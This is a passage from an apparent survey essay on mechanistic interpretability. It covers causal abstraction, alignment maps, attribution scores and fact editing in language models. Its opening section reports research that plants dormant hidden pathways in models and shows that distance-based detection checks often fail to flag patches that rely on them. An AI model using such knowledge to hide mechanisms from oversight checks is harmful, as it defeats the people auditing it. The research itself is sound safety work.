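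*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations that lie beyond a set distance from the usual ones, and classes them as pernicious if the patch also had a sizeable effect. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, give reasons to doubt that such rules work. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off after a patch to see whether the patch had depended on them. The study covered 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

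Liu and Chen tested how well each measure distinguished misleading patches, which produced the expected answer through a planted pathway, from genuine patches that produced the same answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading patches were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. The distance that *reward-lens* uses scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across models and tasks.

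Examining later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each patched model while keeping later MLP neurons within their ranges from ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 or higher whenever a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. On the three larger models, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A refinement that compares combinations helped in most of these cases, but did no better than guessing on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

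An alignment search can be highly accurate without finding the mechanism a network normally uses. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, the search succeeded on 87 to 91 percent of examples in models whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at least 90 percent of those successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. On the task with "is" and "are", where the model's own signal was stronger, 7 percent or less of the successes did. A search thus seems most likely to use a hidden pathway when the normal mechanism is harder to use. Penalising the search for unusual activity in later layers cut the share of pronoun-task successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent, but it also lowered the success rate somewhat.

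These results do not show that hidden pathways are common in unmodified models. In such models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that was not allowed to use the most obvious directions. About 30 percent of its successes on "is" and "are" relied heavily on such neurons, for example 49 out of 154. Liu and Chen call these only candidates, since later layers may have compensated when the researchers restricted them. The low figures for standard methods are reassuring about only one type of pathway, because the same check caught 80 to 94 percent of the planted cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6 percent of those with unusual combinations.

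### Restricting the paths or restricting the interventions

A defender of the all-paths account can respond by counting only the routes that were active on the input. This means multiplying the weight from h2 by its actual activation, much as attribution graphs do, instead of asking how much y would change if h2 changed. In the two-neuron layer this gives 2 × 0 = 0, so the dormant neuron is not counted. The inventory then records actual rather than possible influence, and nobody has to decide which interventions are realistic.

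But whether a component counts as active depends on where we place zero. Suppose h2 were always 3 and the output were y = u + 2h2 − 6. The network would give the same output as before for every input, and h2 would still carry no information, yet it would contribute 6 in every run. We could subtract each component's average, but then we would be comparing this run with other inputs, as with integrated gradients.

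Counting only active routes, as attribution graphs do by default, also leaves out inactivity that matters. On input 0, every component of N is 0, so the inventory of active routes contains nothing that could explain why N outputs "no".

A defender of the difference-making account can instead allow only interventions that lead to states the network enters by itself. This rules out the patch to (0.5, 0.5), and h2 makes no difference because it never varies. If we apply the restriction to p and q as a pair, they can only be (0, 0) or (2, −2). N answers yes on input 1 in both cases, so neither p nor q is relevant to the answer. This seems right for an explanation of an ordinary run, and it corrects the impression that p is relevant, which comes from setting p to zero alone.

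The drawback is that many questions about single components no longer have an answer. On the circle, if h2 is 0.6, h1 can only be 0.8 or −0.8, so we can't ask what a small change in h1 alone would do. We have to ask what a small change in the angle would do instead.

If we apply the restriction strictly, N has only two states, one for each input. In both, a = 1 exactly when p = 2, so we could never separate the effect of a from that of p. The two horns on the Bosphorus pose the same problem because they always sound together. Researchers intervene to break such correlations, so they have to allow some combinations that never occur naturally. We chose to treat p and q as a pair while letting them vary independently of a and b, and that choice determined our conclusion about p.

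The restriction is also hard to enforce, as Liu and Chen's results for unusual combinations show. The usual range also always depends on the set of prompts used. Liu and Chen's planted pathways were inactive on every prompt in the test set, but an untested prompt might still activate one. A researcher who excludes all interventions that activate such a pathway gets a better explanation of the answers already observed, but may learn nothing about what the network would do on that prompt.

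## Whether the choice of framework decides the answer

Neither p nor q was relevant to N's yes when we let them vary only as a pair, but p was relevant when we let them vary separately, even though N itself stayed the same. The most serious objection to the difference-making account is that if researchers may freely choose variables, contrasts and interventions, they can find a choice that makes any given component relevant, and the verdict then reflects that choice more than the network.

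### The variables problem

Franklin-Hall raises a version of this objection against Woodward's theory and calls it the variables problem. The theory gives a test for whether one variable causes another, but it puts few limits on which variables we may use. Franklin-Hall argues that it therefore can't reliably favour explanations at a sensible level of generality. With some variables, a needlessly detailed explanation does as well as a general one, as when the pigeon sees only scarlet and blue triangles. With others, the theory favours explanations so general that they are almost empty. For example, we could define a variable that is 1 whenever N's components are in some state that leads to a yes. Controlling this variable would give us perfect control of the answer, but we learn almost nothing from being told that N answered yes because it was in a yes-producing state.

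A choice of variables can even reverse what a component does. In N, raising q always raises the score, so q = −2 only ever works against a yes. Now suppose we describe N by q and e = p + 2q, instead of by q and p. We lose no information, since p = e − 2q. Both e and q equal −2u, and the score becomes

y = min(1, a + b) + e − q.

On input 1, this gives 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, as before. But if we raise q from −2 to −1 while holding e at −2, the score falls to 0 and the answer changes from yes to no. The answer now depends on q, which was not a cause under any version of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

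To keep e at −2 while q rises to −1, p has to fall from 2 to 0. A natural objection is that we therefore didn't change q alone, and that the fall in p changes the answer. This is right if p is one of the network's real variables and e is not. But researchers who look for features along directions in activation space have already given up the rule that only the original components count, so they need some other reason to reject e.

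### Recoding one circuit as another

The same problem is clearer in a circuit that Geiger and colleagues describe in their paper on computational explanation. The circuit compares two pairs of objects and has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. XNOR is a logic gate that outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Here are the two descriptions of the circuit as separate models, M and M*.

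| | M | M* |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate variables | B1 = XNOR(A1, A2) and B2 = XNOR(A3, A4) | D1 = XNOR(A1, A2) and D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4)) |
| Output | C = XNOR(B1, B2) | C = D2 |

In M*, D2 already holds the final answer, and we could delete D1 without changing the output on any input. In M, the corresponding variable B1 is essential.

We can nevertheless recode M* as M by setting B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2). For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, M* has D1 = 1 and D2 = 0. The recoding gives B1 = 1 and B2 = XNOR(1, 0) = 0, which are the values in M. Every state of one model corresponds to a single state of the other.

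Interventions on M also have counterparts in M*, but the correspondence is not simple. Setting B1 to 0 in M changes the output for these inputs from 0 to 1, while setting D1 to 0 in M* changes nothing. To imitate the intervention on B1, we have to set D1 to 0 and also rewrite the function for D2 so that it gives the opposite of XNOR(A3, A4). D2 then becomes 1, and so does the output.

Forbidding interventions that rewrite functions would exclude the recoding of M*, but it would also rule out the feature v in the rotated network, which was the best candidate for the cause of its output. Geiger and colleagues classify interventions on directions as rewriting functions too, because these interventions replace only part of what determines each neuron. We need a rule that allows v but excludes the recoding, and a theory based only on manipulation and control doesn't provide one.

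### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far recoding can go. They use causal abstraction, where a simpler model has to predict the effects of matching interventions, and let the alignment map be any function that gives each activation of a layer its own new set of coordinates and can be undone. They allow only interventions whose values come from runs on other inputs. Their theorem states that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

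- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them, as one can with finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, each possible output is reachable by some activation.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

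Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that transformers almost certainly meet the second before training, if we treat activations as exact real numbers. The third can fail for models with a large vocabulary, though this seems rare in practice.

In outline, the proof works through the network layer by layer.

1. Countably many inputs produce only countably many activations, but there are uncountably many possible ones. Nearly all possible activations therefore never occur.
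2. The map gives each activation that does occur a new set of coordinates, and no two activations share a value on any coordinate. Each coordinate then works like a serial number, from which a lookup table can read off any variable of the algorithm.
3. An interchange intervention replaces one coordinate with its value from another run. This usually gives a mixture of serial numbers that no ordinary run produces.
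4. The map has to translate this mixture back into an activation, but we may choose which. We choose an unused one that makes the rest of the network give the output the algorithm requires.
5. The spare coordinate preserves the information about earlier variables, so we can repeat the construction in the next layer.

We can do this by hand for N. Either a or b alone is enough to bring N's sum to its cap. We match N to an algorithm with the opposite structure, in which S1 and S2 both copy the input and the answer is yes only if both are 1.

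| S1 and S2 | Activations a, b, p, q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 2, −2 | 1 | yes |
| 1 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, −1 | −1 | no |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 | no |

When S1 and S2 are equal, the activations are those of N's ordinary runs. The other two states occur only under intervention, and we picked their activations only because they give a no. N now agrees with the algorithm under every interchange intervention, but the algorithm's structure comes from the table, not from N. S1 and S2 are each necessary for the yes, although the redundancy of a and b is one of N's main features.

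The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, so it can't be used to map a network that adds onto an algorithm that multiplies. It also guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network's structure and its activations under intervention.

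### Searching for the maps

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned. They compared maps to single neurons, linear maps of the kind used in distributed alignment search, and non-linear maps built from a reversible neural network. They measured accuracy on examples they hadn't used to fit the maps.

They began with the hierarchical equality task and a small three-layer network. With linear maps, accuracy for the two intermediate comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original experiment, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The evidence that these comparisons are easiest to find early in the network therefore depends on the choice of map. With the most complex map, accuracy was more than 80 percent even for an untrained network.

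They also used sentences in which two people appear and then one gives something to the other. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the same order both times. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes, and aligned it perfectly with every model before training. The table shows the results for the largest model, which starts to learn the task around training step 3,000.

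| Map | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| Linear | nearly perfect only in the fully trained model |

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained models. Since these models can't solve the task, the map must have learned much of the solution itself. Perfect accuracy with such a map is therefore poor evidence about the network.

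Geiger and colleagues respond that the maps were strikingly difficult to find, and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of one algorithm in the equality task, which copies the first object and stayed around 50 percent with every map, but not of the other two algorithms for that task or the one for names.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

The problem can also arise without a flexible map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) considered only Boolean algorithms and networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

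The circuit-first search ran every subgraph as a separate network and kept those that computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, it then looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. The algorithm-first search started with two ways of computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps under interchange interventions. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks whether only A is 1 or only B is 1.

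| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Interpretations of all circuits | 45,543 |
| Perfect alignments for the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect alignments, so the search couldn't determine which one the network uses, or where. The counts are also incomplete, because there are 56 such algorithms at this depth and the circuit-first search never treated several neurons as a single gate.

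N is a simpler case. Of the 16 possible sets of its four components, 10 give the right answer on both inputs when we set the rest to zero. Preferring the smallest set doesn't narrow these to one, because a, b and p are each sufficient alone. If we require the exact score, 6 sets remain, and a alone and b alone are tied for the smallest. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that they couldn't single out one explanation by choosing the simplest.

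The problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but going beyond four gates did not reduce them significantly further. The reduction is some reason to hope that large models, which learn many tasks, have fewer competing explanations per neuron than these networks.

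Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers couldn't search the earlier layers, so this doesn't prove that the whole network has as many. But if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can continue it.

The results show that a perfect score on the usual tests is not enough to identify the explanation. Large language models may still behave differently, and many of the counted explanations surely overlap.

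### Tests that disagree

Researchers also have to choose how to test a proposed explanation. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik and co-authors compare three ways to do this when the explanation is written as a simpler computational graph.

- **Interchange interventions:** make matching changes in the network and the explanation, and compare their final outputs.
- **Causal scrubbing:** replace activations only in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and check that the network's output stays the same on average. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses this method.
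- **Local consistency:** translate the network's activations into the explanation's variables, and check each step of the computation separately.

An explanation that meets the full definition of causal abstraction also passes the interchange and local tests. Apart from that, Erik and co-authors think each test probably accepts some explanations that another rejects, though they haven't written out an example for every pair of tests.

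Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing check only the final output, so they can accept what Erik and co-authors call hallucinated circuits. For example, if a network always answers yes, an explanation can contain any intermediate steps and still pass, as long as it also ends in yes. The local test would reject steps that don't match the network's own, but it checks only the immediate effects of each step, and small errors could add up over many steps. None of the three tests specifies how to divide the network into nodes.

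### Restricting the alignment maps

The simplest defence is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy with linear maps followed the largest Pythia model's own performance much more closely than accuracy with non-linear maps did. A linear map is also less able to implement an algorithm of its own. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums of activations, so they can easily use information encoded along a direction.

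Linearity isn't enough to protect N, however. On input 1, its activations are (1, 1, 2, −2). We can split them into two parts at right angles to each other:

(1.5, 1.5, 1.1, −1.7) + (−0.5, −0.5, 0.9, −0.3).

Let S1 and S2 be the strengths of the activations along the directions of the two parts. One part alone gives y = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the other alone gives y = −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. Both scores mean no, while the two parts together give yes. So rotation alone aligns N perfectly with the algorithm that requires both S1 and S2. This happens because N has four components and only two inputs, which leaves many directions to choose from. Wide untrained networks had the same weakness in the original alignment experiments.

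These patches set a to 1.5 or −0.5, outside the range from 0 to 1 that we allowed when we ran Strevens's procedure. Applying the same limit here would exclude them, but we would then be relying on that limit as well as on linearity.

Linear maps can also miss information that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that repeat sequences, in which the direction of a vector stores a symbol and its size stores the symbol's position. No linear map can separate the symbol from its position. They know of no such case in a pretrained language model. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a linear map can still isolate the plane that contains the circle.

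Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features. They admit that they can't formalise their intuition in favour of linearity. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Allowing only linear maps makes false alignments rarer, but it assumes that the features are linear, which is one of the things researchers want to investigate.

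### Requiring success on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs that weren't used to build it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low. This test revealed a failure in an alignment that had looked perfect, which is good evidence that the test can distinguish an algorithm in the network from one in the map. But the same kind of map had succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are.

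*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, shows why the choice of inputs is hard to avoid. In its example, a model has two inputs that are always equal, and only one of them affects the output. A simpler model that attributes the output to the other input can still count as a valid causal abstraction. Similarly, our rotated network outputs x, but if x always equalled z, it would look equally correct to say that the output is z.

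A commenter suggests adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author agrees that this would make its predictions correct, but says the explanation still wouldn't be good because it names the wrong input. This seems right, and in a real network we can check which input the network uses by setting the two separately, even if they never differ in ordinary use.

That solution doesn't generalise completely. Another commenter points out that for any finite set of inputs, we can construct a second network that behaves identically on all of them and differently on one more. No test on finitely many inputs can therefore rule out every wrong explanation. Researchers still have to choose which new inputs matter, so part of the framework remains a choice. But once they have chosen, the network's behaviour on those inputs determines whether the explanation succeeds.

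### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the assumption that every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour. On their view, a network implements an algorithm if some acceptable recoding makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, and they are inclined to accept any recoding. If any recoding is acceptable, M* implements M, but M does not necessarily explain what M* does.

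This is an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on loose definitions of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among an object's parts must match those in the computation. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that even this stricter requirement is too weak if we can define the parts however we like.

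Geiger and colleagues think the weak notion is useful because a recoding provides control. It specifies which changes to the network will produce each result that the algorithm predicts, and it lets us change one variable of the algorithm while leaving the others alone. They doubt that we could ask for more when studying a single system with a fixed set of inputs.

But we usually want to explain more than this. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are either both matched or both mismatched, and we credit her with M. We then expect her to succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down, because she only needs to treat "up" and "down" as values of A3 and A4. B2 then records whether the arrows match, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. This kind of explanation works only if the system itself uses the variables to handle new cases.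 The recoding of M* gives us no reason to expect this, because its B2 is only a combination of D1 and the final answer.

Accuracy can't be the only standard either. If a network labels one mismatched pair as equal, we can write an algorithm that includes this exception and fits perfectly. But under that algorithm, the label doesn't count as a mistake. To call it a mistake, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits less well.

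This reply is persuasive about the word "implements", but the objection still applies to how we decide which implementations explain. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary with the kind of system and the task. They add a way to argue about those restrictions, because predictions about how the network will behave on new inputs or after further training can turn out to be wrong.

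### Several explanations for one behaviour

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to predict behaviour or help someone control it.

The comparison with mechanics holds only when the explanations are equally useful for everything we want to do with them. In N, the circuits a, b and p each reproduce both answers, but they are not equally useful for controlling the behaviour. Removing p stops N from answering yes on input 1, while removing a or b does not. Pluralism is reasonable, but it requires us to say what each explanation is good for.

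*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* instead tests whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying what it is. The method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour, then checks whether linear similarity distinguishes the two groups of variants. A score near 1 means that linear similarity can't distinguish them.

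The paper tests this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with algorithms based on counting. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

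This avoids choosing one of 45,543 descriptions, but it still requires choosing a framework, because the similarity measure is linear and someone has to identify the irrelevant components before making the variants.

### Stating what the evidence can't separate

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class with every claim. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes to the network that the claim concerns. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. A quantity is identifiable up to such a class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and a different value for other classes.

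For example, when a and b are restricted to 0 and 1, interventions on a, b, p and q give the same results in N and its reserve variant, so the two networks belong to one equivalence class. Removing a has the same effect on the yes for input 1 in both networks. But b contributes to the score only in N, because it is just a reserve in the variant. We therefore need a different kind of evidence, such as the value of r, to tell whether b contributes.

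Joshi and colleagues apply this to a model's refusals. They distinguish three questions: whether an activation is correlated with refusing, whether changing it changes how often the model refuses a set of prompts, and whether a particular change would have made the model refuse one prompt that it answered. A correlation doesn't establish that changing the activation has an effect, and an average effect over the set doesn't establish what would have happened on a single prompt.

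This practice doesn't prevent a researcher from choosing a convenient estimand, but it lets others see the choice and object to it. It also shows that some apparent disagreements are answers to different questions. For example, "N still outputs yes without a" and "N doesn't output yes without both a and b" are both true. The hardest part is listing the equivalence class. Nobody can list it completely for a language model, and the counts by Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may be enormous.

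### Whether influence measures escape the objection

Defenders of the all-paths account might take this as a reason to stop asking which components are relevant. One graph can serve many questions, so they don't need to choose a contrast for each one. They still have to choose variables, and often a baseline and a pruning threshold.

Recoding N by e and q affects influence as much as it affects relevance. Raising q by 1 raises the score by 1 if the other variable is p, but lowers it by 1 if the other variable is e. The route from the input through q therefore contributes −2 in one description and +2 in the other. The signed influence of u on y is the same in both, but we can't tell from it which component is responsible.

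The choice of baseline also changes which components get credit. Averaging slopes from u = 0 splits the credit for the yes between a and b, while averaging from u = 0.5 gives them none. Pruning N's graph at the standard threshold of 80 percent leaves only p and q. Those two components alone give a score of 0 and the answer no, so the pruned graph isn't one of the ten sets that reproduce N's behaviour.

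Attribution graphs have one advantage. Researchers train the transcoder without using any algorithm they hope to find, so they are less likely to build that algorithm into the units, which can happen in an alignment search with flexible maps. A difference-making study can get the same protection by fixing its features before anyone proposes an algorithm.

Both accounts could also allow only the network's own neurons and weights as variables. This would exclude e, the recoding of M* and the two alignments that made a and b look indispensable. It would also exclude v from the rotated network, so both accounts would have to describe that network using h1 and h2, each of which carries an input that does not affect the output.

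## Which account better predicts and changes behaviour

Researchers who disagree about the right variables for a network can still compare what their answers let them do. They may want to predict how the network will behave on untried inputs, change its behaviour, or check that they haven't missed a way it could produce a behaviour they want to prevent. Geiger and colleagues include some of these aims in their account of explanation, where explaining a fact means finding what makes a difference to it, answering what-if questions about it and gaining some control over it, at least in principle. But a list of components that is useful for one aim may be useless for another.

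### Attribution scores as forecasts

An attribution score estimates how much a component contributes to an output, usually from gradients. Attribution can score every component at once, while ablation takes a separate run for each. The all-paths account gains support if scores that count every route reliably predict the effects of interventions. If high-scoring components turn out not to matter to the target behaviour, or low-scoring ones turn out to matter, we need difference-making tests to correct the scores.

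*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports close agreement between components' scores and the effects of removing their contributions. Researchers removed one component's contribution from the input to later attention layers, or to later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. In Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between score and damage within a layer was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. It was at least 0.72 in the smaller Pythia models. This is good evidence that the scores measure general importance. But the damage is averaged over everything the model does when predicting ordinary text, so a component can rank high without deciding any particular answer.

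*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tests scores on narrower tasks. The researchers used several methods to select autoencoder latents, then ablated the selected latents on new prompts. For every combination of model and task, latents selected by attribution had larger average effects than those selected by correlation, a rank test or a trained classifier's weights. The other methods all rely on statistical association, so the result shows that using the network's wiring helps. The study didn't compare attribution with difference-making tests, so it doesn't show that influence scores do better than those tests.

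*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested attribution graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns by changing features slightly and comparing the effects on other features with the graphs' edge weights. The effects and weights agreed substantially, but less so in longer conversations, probably because more of the effects there depend on interactions that gradients miss. The test covered only the 40 between-layer edges with the largest weights in each graph, so edges with smaller weights could still have large effects.

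Low scores may be uninformative. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the effects of ablating words in two models' written reasoning. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The researchers suspect this is because most tokens have low scores, so noise matters more. The study scored pieces of text, but the same could happen with a network's components. A ranking may then be reliable for the highest-scoring components but not for the low-scoring ones that researchers would like to rule out.

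Some scores explain a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, and the model itself may not use what the probe uses. The protocol in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore checks such scores by ablating or steering features and measuring the language model's behaviour. It compares each result with a run in which the autoencoder reconstructs the activation without edits, since otherwise reconstruction errors would count as effects of the feature.

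### Locating a fact and editing it

A natural way to change what a model says about a fact is to find where the model stores it and edit that place. If such edits worked best where activations most influence the answer, that would support the all-paths account. Defenders of difference-making would expect the edits to work only when the search and the edit share the same target and contrast.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising, to locate facts in a language model, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

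1. Run the model normally and save its activations. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one text position in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Calculate what share of the lost probability returns. If it rises to 0.462, the share is (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

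On average, the effects were largest in fairly early layers, so Meng and colleagues designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP in those layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing and editing agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tried each edit at nine layers separately and measured the rise in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

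At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

One weakness is that ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other editing problems. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with another model, another dataset and another way of locating facts. Tracing therefore seems a poor guide to the best layer even when there is room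 for it to help.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing indicates where activations carry a fact during an ordinary run, whereas editing requires knowing where a change to the weights will have the desired effect. Defenders of difference-making warn about this kind of mismatch. One of the editing problems tests whether this mismatch explains the failure, because it uses the same noisy prompt as tracing and the same goal of raising the probability of the true answer. The link with tracing became stronger, but tracing still added only about 3 percentage points, so the mismatch accounts for little of the failure.

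Another possible reason is that an edit at one layer can override what many other layers contribute. This happens in N. On input 1, setting a to zero leaves the answer at yes, but setting a to −1 gives min(1, −1 + 1) + 2 − 2 = 0, which changes the answer to no. On input 0, setting q to 1 produces a yes, although q only works against a yes in ordinary runs. If an edit can use any value, it can change the answer through a component that is redundant, or even through one that normally works against the new answer.

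Tracing still has some use for editing, because it drew attention to the last word of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other positions.

Later work casts doubt on using successful edits as evidence of where a behaviour is located in a model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers became more truthful when researchers steered 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had picked the 16 heads where probes best told true answers from false ones. Steering 16 random heads by the same method worked much less well, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

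Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by fine-tuning the model while allowing changes only there. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but editing random heads often did too. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them were just as effective alone, though none of the 5 had high probing accuracy.

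The experiment weakens a common argument for both influence and difference-making, though it doesn't compare the two, since the original heads came from probes. If one head in five can make a model more truthful after a good enough search, a successful edit at a head gives little reason to think the head was responsible for truthfulness before. But Wang and Veitch found that the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so those heads may matter to how the model rates given answers even if they have no special effect on what it writes.

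### Predicting whether an answer is right

Prediction on new inputs gives better support to difference-making. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether knowing how a model solves a task helps to predict when it will get an answer wrong. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

- choosing the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary;
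- deciding whether a price lies between two others;
- recalling facts about people, places and things;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions;
- following an instruction.

The paper's strongest method, counterfactual simulation, relies on a causal model of the task. For the sentences with names, that model's main variable is whether the right answer is the first or second name mentioned.

1. Use distributed alignment search to find the subspace that carries this variable.
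2. Run the model on a new sentence, record its answer and save the subspace's value.
3. Patch that value into several sentences that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the model now picks the name in the position it chose for the new sentence.

A high count suggests that the new answer came from the mechanism that produced the earlier right answers, and a low count suggests that it didn't and is more likely to be wrong.

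Huang and colleagues compared this with two simpler approaches. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer. The other trains a probe on activations chosen without knowledge of the mechanism. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer but made the model less accurate. The table shows each method's score for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For each simpler approach, it shows the best version.

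| Task and change to the prompts | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, in another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Facts, with other examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, with a distracting addition | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Instructions, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

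Huang and colleagues tried 10 changes to the prompts. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of them and improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. On unchanged prompts its advantage was smaller, and on exam questions confidence did better, scoring 0.810 against 0.785. The researchers suggest that confidence did better there because the exam questions come from many subjects and share little except their format, so the causal model leaves out most of what the language model does.

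None of the rival methods is an influence score, so these results don't directly compare the two accounts. The closest comparison is with probes on the layer's activations outside the variable's subspace. These activations also have some effect on the output, but probes on them scored only 0.541 for names in another language and 0.556 for the new currency format. Affecting the output was therefore not enough to make an activation a good sign of whether the answer was right.

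The choice of target behaviour also affected the score. The 0.856 for prices comes from a version that uses a hand-written rule to decide which answer the model's text expresses. A version that only compares the probabilities of the first few tokens scored 0.624, about the same as confidence.

However, some subspaces in early layers predicted correctness poorly even though they passed a causal test, interchange interventions, with high accuracy. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these values easily whether or not it answers correctly, so the values can affect every answer without indicating which ones are wrong.

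### Circuits on other inputs

Researchers can test a circuit in a similar way, by running it on prompts they didn't use to find it. If the circuit captures what matters to the behaviour, it should keep working.

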